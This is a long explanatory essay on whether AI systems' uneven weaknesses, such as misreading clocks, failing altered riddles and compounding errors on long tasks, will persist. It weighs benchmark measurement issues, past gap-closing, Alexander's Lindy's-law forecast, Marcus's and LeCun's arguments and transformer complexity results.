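# Will the weaknesses of current AI systems last? How fast past gaps have closed and how to forecast the rest

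## What "shallow" means and how a weakness is measured

The strongest artificial intelligence (AI) systems do work that very few people can do, but they also fail at some tasks that most people learn as children. This unevenness is often called the jagged frontier. *Technical Performance*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey of AI, illustrates it with models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad but cannot reliably tell the time. A capability gap is a task, or kind of task, on which AI systems do clearly worse than people. Some researchers think the remaining gaps are temporary defects, and others think they are signs of a lasting limit.

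By late 2026 the contrast had grown sharper. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he worked with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Volunteers compiled it within a day and ran several separately written checkers on it. The communities around Lean and its mathematics library certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

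Two months earlier, the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analog clocks, got 66.7% of the clock faces right, while people got 90.7%, according to Illingworth (2026) in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*. That model was GPT-5.6 Sol, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, so the comparison so far is between two companies' systems. But the contrast also holds within GPT-5.6 Sol, which scores 83.0% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for a later model. Nobody would expect a person who did that well on those problems to misread a third of the clock faces. Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence behind the Riemann proof does not reach far beyond mathematics and coding, and that models could solve the hardest problems in those fields while struggling to plan a wedding.

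### Four failures from 2025

The word "shallowness" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns against building AI that surpasses people. They wrote that a reader who knows where to look can "see a shallowness" in the AIs of mid-to-late 2025. The book's online resources include a page, *The Shallowness of Current AIs*, with four places to look:

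- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got stuck in repetitive loops while playing a simple Pokémon video game.
- KataGo, in 2022 one of the best Go players in the world, had a blind spot. Researchers found a predictable series of moves that made it blunder as even an amateur would not.
- Models that take pictures as well as text struggled with clocks and calendars, on problems that most American fourth graders (children of nine or ten) can handle.
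- Models failed altered versions of a well-known riddle about a doctor. In the usual version a surgeon says of an injured boy "he is my son", though the boy's father has just died, and the answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. If someone rewrites the story so that it has a plain answer, a model may still produce the trick one.

Shallowness is competence that fails when a familiar task is slightly changed, repeated many times or pursued for long. The failures it covers differ more than the single word suggests. The riddle is the clearest case, since the model solves the original but fails when it is slightly edited. In Pokémon, each button press is easy, but keeping thousands of them directed at a goal is hard. KataGo, a Go program rather than a language model, was superb against ordinary play but could not handle an unusual style.

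Clocks are a less clear case, because a model that misreads them might simply lack the skill. A little evidence still suggests that the weakness was shallow. *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*, from The Decoder, mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. The best score on ClockBench at its launch was 13.3%. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but this gap is roughly what we would expect if models could read familiar dials but not unfamiliar ones.

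Yudkowsky and Soares do not take their list to show that the AIs are stupid across the board. They say human strengths and weaknesses are a poor guide to what will be hard for an AI. They add that the field is making progress and that "it's not clear how long this shallowness will last".

### How training produces uneven abilities

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the function predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) in a huge collection of text. A program compares the prediction with the actual word and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction better. This repeats an enormous number of times. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work, a stage called post-training. Improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's *AI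 Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes an international scientific assessment.

No one writes a procedure that tells a modern AI how to read a clock. In the *Resources for Chapter 2* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers grow a modern AI, whereas they handcraft ordinary software. A developer therefore can't inspect the program to see which easy tasks it will fail, so someone has to think of each task and try it. IPTC (2026), a research center in Madrid, explains that a clock reader must find the hands, judge which way they point and turn that into a time. A mistake at any of these steps gives the same wrong answer, so the cause may stay hidden even after a test reveals the failure.

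A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out and check intermediate steps before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program grades the results, and whatever led to good results is made more likely. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models are now trained this way, and they have improved most on complex problems whose answers are easy to verify.

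That partly explains the unevenness, since Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. But a clock face has a right answer too, and a programmer could generate millions of labeled clocks. The ClockBench paper, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, suggests that reading a clock may require reasoning within the image, whereas models do most of their reasoning in text.

### Measuring a gap

ClockBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Its creator, Alek Safar, launched it in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. A model has to decide whether the clock shows a valid time and, if it does, report the hours and minutes (plus any seconds or date shown) in a set format. In further questions, it must add or subtract time, rotate a hand by a given angle or convert the reading to another time zone.

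With 180 faces, a score of 66.7% means 120 correct readings, and luck alone could move it by about seven points in either direction. A three-point lead over another model would therefore mean very little, but the 24-point gap between the best model and people is much larger than that margin.

The human baseline is the score of people tested on the same tasks, and it deserves as much suspicion as the model's score. ClockBench launched with a baseline from five people. ARC Prize, a foundation that makes tests of general intelligence, tried its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark on about 500 members of the public. The benchmark is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with a human player.

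Whether a system is "below human level" depends on which humans it is compared with and how performance is measured. ARC Prize first used the second-best person on each level as its baseline. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this let luck distort the scores, because on at least one level an unlucky early choice put the minimum number of moves out of reach. For later comparisons, ARC Prize used the median among players who completed the level, which excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. People can solve every one of these games, yet by that estimate a system that scored 50% would be ahead of the average tester.

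A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, so a better model could score at most 2.4 points higher.

A high score can also mislead because of contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. Safar keeps the full ClockBench set private for this reason. OpenAI had the same worry about ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the old version to 39.0% on the new one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Still, the 100% score alone was badly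 misleading about how Astra performs on flaws that are new to it.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses. The first lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes down. The second also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at the same effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the first harness and 98.6% in the second. Its best result in the second was 99.9%.

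ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and defends both. The plain harness tests every company's model under identical conditions, and the richer one is closer to how each company intends people to use its model. For whether weaknesses last, the size of the difference between the scores matters more than which score is right. If better memory software can remove most of a gap in an existing model, the gap was not good evidence of a deep limit in that model.

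### What "the model cannot do it" means

SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solves 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Researchers write the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds as pass@k, so 68.7% is the model's pass@4.

If the model had a 55.9% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Instead, it failed nearly a third of them all four times, so the failures are concentrated in certain tasks. "Cannot" is a fair description of the model's performance on those tasks, but not on the ones it solved on a second or third try.

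The opposite measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Astra solves 88.0% of SRE-Bench tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. If its chance of success were the same on every task, it would get all four attempts right only about 60% of the time (0.88⁴), and somewhat more often if its failures cluster on certain tasks.

Which number matters depends on whether anyone can recognize a good answer. A mathematician using Lean can discard a thousand failed proofs and keep the one that passes. Someone who relies on a model to read a clock can't filter out wrong answers this way, so the model has to be right every time. Part of the gap in performance between work on the Riemann hypothesis and reading a clock may come from this difference in what counts as success.

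Tools also make it harder to say what a model cannot do. Two models older than Astra could barely play ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. When ARC Prize later gave Astra a place to run its own code, the model wrote small programs for each game, including a maze solver and a tracker for moving guards. The human testers had no such help, and ARC Prize credits those results to the model and its tools together. A model that succeeds only with tools can do the job for a user who supplies them, but a critic can still correctly say that the model alone cannot.

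### Three questions, and two kinds of limit

People arguing about these failures often conflate three questions: whether developers will overcome a given weakness, whether weaknesses of that kind will stop appearing, and when either will happen.

If a model learned to read clocks as well as people do, that weakness would be gone, but this would be little evidence about whether models fail other very easy tasks that no one has tried yet. A steady flow of newly reported weaknesses also doesn't show that as many remain as before, because researchers build new tests from whatever current models fail. ARC Prize does this openly, designing each generation of its benchmark to go beyond the previous one. A better sign would be how hard people have to search to find an easy task that the best models fail, but hardly anyone measures that.

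A forecast can just as easily be wrong only about timing. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Tao was right that it could happen, but his date was off by 24 years.

A limit of today's method may not be a limit of the whole field. Large language models (LLMs) might never read clocks reliably, but some other kind of system might do it next year. Yudkowsky and Soares make this distinction in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* They discuss LLMs because that approach is currently working, and they expect the field to look for others if it stalls. Claiming a limit for the whole field is much stronger. Every capability gap concerns something that human brains already do somehow, so a skeptic would need a reason why no machine could do it. It is easier to argue that a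 machine could do it but nobody will find out how for decades.

In practice, the line between an old method and a new one is blurry. People used to say that language models think in a single pass and cannot carry out long chains of reasoning, which was a fair description of the models at the time. Developers then trained models to write out their reasoning, review it and extend it. Most of the objection no longer applied, though each word still comes from one pass through the network. This could be described as a language model overcoming a limit or as a new method built on top of a language model. Anyone who predicts that language models will never do something therefore has to say what would still count as a language model.

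## The case that the remaining weaknesses will close

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects most of the remaining weaknesses to disappear, as the single-pass objection did. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's February 2026 episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, raised the worry that whenever developers supply one missing piece of human intelligence, people notice that another is missing. Amodei answered that he sees a stronger record of such barriers "seeming like a big deal and then kind of dissolving". He recalled that critics asked how a model could keep track of nouns and verbs, then said that it had grammar without meaning, then that it could not reason.

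Amodei says some barriers are real, including the need for data and perhaps the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job as an employee does. But he gave a 90% chance that the world will have what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and his hunch, at about even odds, was that it would take one to three years. His company sells these models, so his confidence is weak evidence by itself. His arguments are stronger evidence, and people outside the AI companies make them too.

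### Barriers that fell

The simplest argument is that developers have overcome earlier weaknesses that critics called fundamental, so they will probably overcome today's too. Scott Alexander described this pattern in 2022 in *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his account, someone releases a new AI that does amazing things, and someone else, usually the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, shows that it fails terribly at trivial tasks and argues that those tasks require true intelligence. Alexander expected the next versions to fix the flaws because, as he recalls in another post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, developers had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's earlier lists for the GPT language models.

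In 2022, image generators often could not put the objects in a prompt into the right relations. A reader called Vitor thought that this skill, an example of compositionality (the ability to build a whole out of parts in the right relations), was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a machine with all of a person's mental abilities, and offered to bet on it. In June 2022, Vitor and Scott Alexander agreed on a set of prompts and a deadline of June 2025. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, declared victory a month after the deadline. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, granted that Alexander had won on the bet's specific terms, but not that anyone had solved compositionality.

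Marcus had held the same view in 2022. He accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. In a later comment thread on Astral Codex Ten, a critic wrote that Marcus's main claim in 2022 had been that more training data alone would not fix poor reasoning or hallucination (confidently stating made-up facts), and that this still seemed true. The reply was that current models handle all of Marcus's old examples of GPT-2's failures perfectly well.

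Both can be right. Developers improved reasoning a great deal, partly through a new kind of training rather than more text. That supports the critic's claim about text, but not the expectation that the weakness would last.

AI also seems to be closing gaps faster. A chart in *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a talk published by MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, shows AI taking until 2015 to reach human level on benchmarks from 1998, and much less time on later ones.

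Still, induction from past gaps has a statistical flaw. Today's weaknesses are the ones left over after others were fixed, so they are not a random sample of all the weaknesses people have named. If developers had closed eight gaps out of ten, we could not give the last two an 80% chance of closing, because the methods that worked on the other eight have not closed them. To forecast better than by counting, we need to know what closed the old gaps and whether it applies to the remaining ones.

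### What closed them

**Larger and broader training runs.** OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a small collection of mostly literary text, and getting better at predicting that text did little to help it with other kinds. It trained GPT-2 on a broad range of internet text, and Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that this was when skills began to carry over. Given a list of house sizes and prices, the model would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem. It didn't need separate training for this because predicting varied text well involves a huge number of skills. In 2017 Amodei wrote down what he thought mattered: computing power, the amount and breadth of data, training time, a training objective that keeps working at large scale, and numerical stability. He thinks clever special-purpose methods matter much less.

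**Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks** strengthens useful habits, such as breaking a problem into parts or going back to correct a mistake. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says in a passage quoted by Willison (2025) that models "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning' to humans". Amodei reports that scores on many such tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Each doubling of training time therefore adds about the same number of points, so each equal gain takes more training than the last. Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that this kind of training would need about a million times more computing power to produce a gain like that between two GPT generations.

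**Reasoning at answer time.** A language model produces each word by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, so it takes the same number of consecutive computing steps per word whether the question is easy or hard. If it must answer at once, it can't solve a problem that needs a longer chain of steps unless it has learned a shortcut. Writing out the steps removes this limit, because the model reads each written step on the next pass. For example, it can add two long numbers as a series of small additions with the carries written down. It can also reread its work and abandon a bad start. In the online resources to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall the objection that models were limited to a single pass. Developers got around that limit while keeping the same basic kind of network.

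**Tools and memory.** A model can use the notes and tools that a harness supplies, and it can also learn within a single session from the text it is given. Amodei says that a million tokens (word fragments) would take a person days or weeks to read, and that going beyond a million is an engineering problem, not a research problem. But *Current Limitations of LLMs* (July 2026), an essay, notes that models recall facts less accurately from very long texts, and that the summaries they write to save space often mangle or omit what matters. How much better memory would help probably depends on the task. On ARC-AGI-3, the richer harness removed nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's shortfall.

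These methods have made models much more reliable on short tasks. According to the same July essay, GPT-4 succeeded 29% of the time on tasks that take a person four minutes, and three years later Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded 99% of the time. By the essay's arithmetic, if a model errs 10% of the time and a second pass catches 90% of the errors, the error rate falls to 1% (0.1 × 0.1) at twice the cost. But this assumes that the second pass does not tend to miss the same errors as the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on SRE-Bench clustered on certain tasks, which suggests that the second pass would often miss them too.

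All of this works best where a program can check the answer, as Amodei himself says. His remaining doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery. He is almost sure that models will learn to do this work too, because he already sees training on checkable tasks improve performance on uncheckable ones. If he is wrong, he expects models to do all the checkable tasks but only some of the others.

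### A published weakness becomes a target

Visible weaknesses attract effort. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "The researchers in this field can see the obstacles". Companies compete on published scores and pay for improvements. Patel quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes part of the gains on benchmarks to billions of dollars paid to doctors and other experts for questions and example answers in exactly the areas tested. Clock reading fits this pattern so far. The best score on ClockBench rose about fivefold in the test's first year but is still well below the human score.

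A commenter on *Current Limitations of LLMs* drew a less hopeful conclusion from the same incentive. People's mental abilities tend to go together, so a top score on a college entrance exam helps predict how well someone will do in an office job. But once a test becomes famous, AI companies train for it, and a high score no longer predicts much about what else a model can do. The model has improved at one more narrow skill, and its abilities are still uneven. On this view, benchmarks cover a tiny share of all tasks, and real jobs consist mostly of tasks they don't cover.

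The reply in that thread was that companies had been working on the ARC-AGI series for years and a twelve-year-old could still beat the models, so money and attention were evidently not enough to reach any score they wanted. That part of the reply was soon out of date, because within months Astra was scoring above OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester. The other part now looks stronger. If a year of attention really can fix any chosen weakness, that matters a great deal, since AI systems that do AI research could supply the attention.

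The two commenters also disagreed about how much a model learns when it learns to pass a test. The optimist thought models acquire whole categories of skill, perhaps a few dozen in all. For instance, models that learned to write could also write poetry without much separate training.

The incentive argument is convincing for weaknesses that someone can identify, measure and sell a fix for, but it gives much less reason to expect progress on small, odd failures that nobody has written a test for.

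### If today's method runs out

Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that even if language models will never be enough, it does not follow that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do whatever a human mind can, must be far away. Many people draw that conclusion from the view that AI needs a new paradigm. Marcus took that view in 2022, answering the question in his title *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* with "Probably so". Alexander asks how large the new idea would have to be, and how long ideas of that size take to arrive.

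He arranges AI methods in a family tree, with neural networks dating from the 1950s, modern deep learning from about 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, from 2017. In his account, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, would keep deep learning but drop language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. So the advance the skeptics call for would be about as big as the transformer, or at most about as big as deep learning.

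Alexander estimates the wait for the next major advance using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects an equally large advance in about nine years. He expects one as large as deep learning in about sixteen years. He gives a 25% chance that the first comes within three years, and the same chance that the second comes within five.

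He gives these figures without the algebra, but a standard piece of reasoning reproduces them. Let *a* be the number of years since the last advance, and suppose that today falls at a random point in the gap between that advance and the next. The fraction of the gap already behind us is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *t* years if the whole gap is at most *a* + *t* years long, which means that the fraction behind us is at least *a*/(*a* + *t*). The chance of that is

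1 − *a*/(*a* + *t*) = *t*/(*a* + *t*).

This equals one half when *t* = *a*, which is Lindy's law, and one quarter when *t* = *a*/3.

| Size of advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| Neural networks (1950s) | about 70 | about 23 years | about 70 years | about 210 years |

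The 25% dates do not depend much on the exact formula. If advances arrived at a constant average rate with the same nine-year median, the chance would reach 25% after 3.7 years instead of three.

They depend much more on the choice of row. Someone who thinks neural networks were the wrong starting point should use the bottom row, where even a 25% chance takes more than two decades. Alexander rules this out because the human brain is a neural network. The general approach can therefore work, though our version of it may not.

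Another gap in the argument is that the formula gives the chance of an advance as large as the transformer, but such an advance might not fix the weakness in question. If only half of such advances would fix it, the 25% becomes about 12%. A new method also takes time to develop, and five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of those years building up computing power, which they now have. He also thinks the growing number of researchers, and eventually AI's own contribution, will make the wait for the next advance shorter than Lindy's law implies.

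He also predicts that if language models stop improving, companies will need only "a few months of confusion" to try the existing alternatives. That seems too short. Patel points out in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that OpenAI took two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, its first reasoning model, though the idea looks simple in hindsight. But the weaker conclusion still holds. Even if a new method is needed, it could arrive by the early 2030s, and anyone confident of a much longer wait needs a further reason.

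### Why Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind

Patel was for some time a prominent advocate of longer timelines. In a 2025 essay, he argued that language models make poor employees because they lack continual learning. He compared correcting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. That December he still thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He also found it "super implausible" that automated researchers would work out AGI while lacking the basic learning abilities of a child.

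Less than a year later, Patel had come to expect nearly that. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He expects it to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

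One of his reasons is that AI already speeds up AI research. METR, an independent evaluator, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Anthropic found that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's research and development, up from under 1% in February.

His other main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the fall of 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. (The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, came out a week after his essay.) Patel accepts Ord's point that AI has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields of mathematics. But he thinks this matters less in AI research, where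 a company mainly wants to know which recipe trains a better model, and where persistence and a talent for combining known ideas help a lot. He gives the example of the transformer, whose central ingredient researchers already knew. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have invented it two years sooner.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but cannot be his video editor. He has changed his mind about who will close this gap, and now expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

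Patel's forecast is therefore only as good as the claim that AI can do the *relevant* research. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman engineers within a few years and that experiments will become far easier, but doubts that this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". Patel is probably right if the missing advance is a recombination of known ideas, as Douglas thinks the transformer was, but faster experiments may help less if it is something stranger.

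Other well-informed people still disagree widely about the odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029, meaning that AI speeds up its own improvement until it surpasses every human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the odds above 50% and Ege Erdil at about 20%, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

### Are the remaining problems of the same kind?

The main objection to this argument is that past successes are weak evidence if the remaining problems differ in kind from the ones already solved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this "a very fundamental thing". The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, made a version of the objection the following month that is harder to dismiss, because it relies on the same record of progress that optimists cite.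 He argued that developers had solved general understanding, learning from a few examples, and reasoning, which he had once thought would be enough for AGI, but were not. The record of progress is therefore also evidence that people underestimate how many barriers there are.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Patel's earlier essay in its comments on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He suspects that people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning already does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree, and both are improving. Amodei adds that a model trains on trillions of words, far more than a child encounters, because it starts from random numbers while the child starts with a brain shaped by evolution.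 Training therefore has to supply some of what evolution gave the child.

There is also evidence that methods developed for one problem can work on others. Patel notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation and then found that it could generate images, and that reasoning training began with high school math and simple code before it proved useful elsewhere. This is the best reply to the objection that the remaining gaps are unlike the earlier ones, since a method that works on many kinds of problem can also close a new kind of gap.

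But a difference of degree can still take decades to close, so it matters whether models are getting better at learning new things. Patel suggests measuring how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that test, and OpenAI's models went from under 1% on it to more than 60%, even in the plain harness. That is strong evidence that these systems can learn an unfamiliar task. It is much weaker evidence that they can learn what a video editor learns in the first six months on the job, because a puzzle game is short, its rules stay fixed, and the player knows for certain when a level is over.

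## The case that the failures show a lasting limit

Models used to fail at many tasks they can now do, so a current failure is not yet evidence of a limit. Anyone who argues that the failures will last has to name a cause that more training, larger models and better software would not remove. Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, the writer Taylor Lunt and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, have each named a different one. Computer scientists have also proved theorems about what the network inside a language model can compute. Because the causes differ, evidence against one may not weaken the case for the others.

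### Matching words without modeling the world

Marcus thinks language models have learned what good answers sound like without learning enough about the things those answers describe. In *AGI versus "broad, shallow intelligence"*, he calls the models broad because they can attempt many kinds of problems, and shallow because their answers sound like good ones but are rarely trustworthy.

Marcus mentions river-crossing puzzles. In the best-known one, a farmer has to ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. If he leaves them alone together, the wolf will eat the goat or the goat will eat the cabbage. If the puzzle is changed so that the boat holds all three, one trip is enough, but a system that relies on the wording may still recite the old seven-crossing solution. Marcus wants a system that reasons about boats and rivers instead.

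Marcus thinks current systems lack an explicit model of the world, meaning a record of which objects there are, where they are and what rules they follow, which the system can consult and update. Programmers usually write such records in symbols, as in algebra or code. He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines such symbols with neural networks. In work published in 1998, he found that the neural networks of the time could not reliably extend a general rule beyond the range of their training examples, and he traces today's failures to the same problem. If he is right, more data will widen the range in which a model is dependable, but the failures will continue outside it. This is why he doesn't change his view when a new model passes his old examples.

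Marcus grants that particular failures come and go, perhaps because companies respond to the examples people share, but says that no system is robust across all the variations. Almost no evidence could count against that claim. People aren't robust across all variations either, and many will quickly say that a pound of bricks weighs more than a pound of feathers. So the dispute is about how often people and AI systems fail, which a list of failures can't settle.

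A fair test would use several hundred new variations on familiar puzzles, kept secret, and give all of them to both people and models. If models did no worse on the altered versions than on the originals, and no worse than people, Marcus would be wrong about current systems. If training models on altered river-crossing puzzles fixed their errors on those puzzles but didn't improve their performance on the next family of puzzles, that would be good evidence for his view.

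### Errors that compound

LeCun's best-known argument is about length. Language models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce each piece of text from the pieces before it. Let *e* be the chance that any one piece takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and let *n* be the number of pieces. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is correct is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

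With *e* = 0.01 and *n* = 500, this is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step would almost never finish a page without a mistake.

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes the slides in which LeCun presented the formula and concluded that autoregressive LLMs cannot be made factual or controllable. His posts copied on a Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), address the objection that developers can make *e* smaller. He accepts that training reduces the problem but says it cannot eliminate it. He proposes a model that is as fluent but not autoregressive.

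| Chance of error per step | Length at which success falls to 50% | Chance of 500 correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 steps | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 693 steps | 61% |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 95% |

The last column shows that training matters a great deal. But LeCun is right that for any fixed *e* above zero, the chance of success approaches zero as length increases.

The algebra is correct, but whether it describes real systems depends on its assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: the chance of error is the same at every step, errors are independent, and errors are never corrected.

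*Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. The assumption makes a large difference. If 1% of all steps are wrong but every error falls in the same tenth of the answers, nine answers in ten are flawless at any length. The clustered failures on SRE-Bench suggest that real errors bunch together to some extent.

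Fridman asked whether the process might correct itself. If it can, the third assumption fails, and this does the most damage to the argument. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Let *r* be the chance, at each step, that a system which has gone wrong gets back on track. Working this through, the chance of being on track after *n* steps is

*r*/(*e* + *r*) + [*e*/(*e* + *r*)] × (1 − *e* − *r*)ⁿ.

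If *r* = 0, this is LeCun's formula again. If *r* is above zero, the second term shrinks toward zero and the chance of being on track levels off at *r*/(*e* + *r*). With *e* = 0.01 as before and *r* = 0.1, a wrong turn lasts ten steps on average. The chance of being on track at step 500 is about 91%, compared with 0.7% in the earlier calculation, which had the same rate of new mistakes per correct step.

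LeCun's formula gives the chance that every step was right, while the other gives the chance that the work is right at the end. Only the final version of a proof or a computer program counts, but an agent that can delete files or send money may make a mistake it can't undo. If one error in fifty is beyond repair, the agent has about a 90% chance of avoiding such an error over 500 steps, but only 37% over 5,000. Compounding errors are therefore still a problem for long tasks with irreversible steps, though they build up much more slowly than the original figure suggests.

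The proof of the Riemann hypothesis gives a sense of how far error correction can go. A system that couldn't revise its work would need an error rate below about one in 25 million lines to have an even chance of writing 17 million lines without a mistake. Nobody thinks Claude is that careful. But Lean can reject a faulty step and let the system try again, and LeCun could attribute much of the success to the checker.

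Long tasks without a proof checker are therefore a better test. A video game is one example, since the player gets feedback but nobody marks each move right or wrong. Latent Space's round-up of the OpenAI launch includes a report that GPT-6 Astra became Pokémon champion in about 18 hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol took almost 97 hours and GPT-5.5 had not finished after 218.

Researchers could test LeCun's argument by estimating a model's error rate *e* on single steps, then letting it revise freely on long tasks and measuring how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. He would be right about the systems people actually use if success over *n* steps fell as fast as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, and wrong if it levelled off or fell far more slowly. Miranda proposes a test of this kind for models that work with a checker.

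His wider case does not depend on the formula. In a lecture reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, he said that existing systems understand the world less well than a housecat does, and that predicting the next word is "kind of a hack". He thinks these systems cannot plan or interact meaningfully with the physical world. This is close to Marcus's complaint, and evidence about repair does little to weaken it.

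### What a network can compute in one pass

An old objection to language models is that they think in a single pass through a fixed stack of layers. In 2023 the computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a precise version of this limit. They showed that if the numbers inside a transformer have limited precision, it can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems by growing wider for longer inputs, without growing deeper.

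One example is a shell game in which someone puts a ball under one of five cups and then repeatedly swaps two of them. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right, no fixed number of layers is enough to find the ball after an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

The problem becomes easy if the model can write down intermediate steps. After each swap it writes down which cup the ball is under, and the next pass needs only that note and the next swap. More generally, Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that a transformer can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, if the number of written steps can grow as a polynomial in the length of the input.

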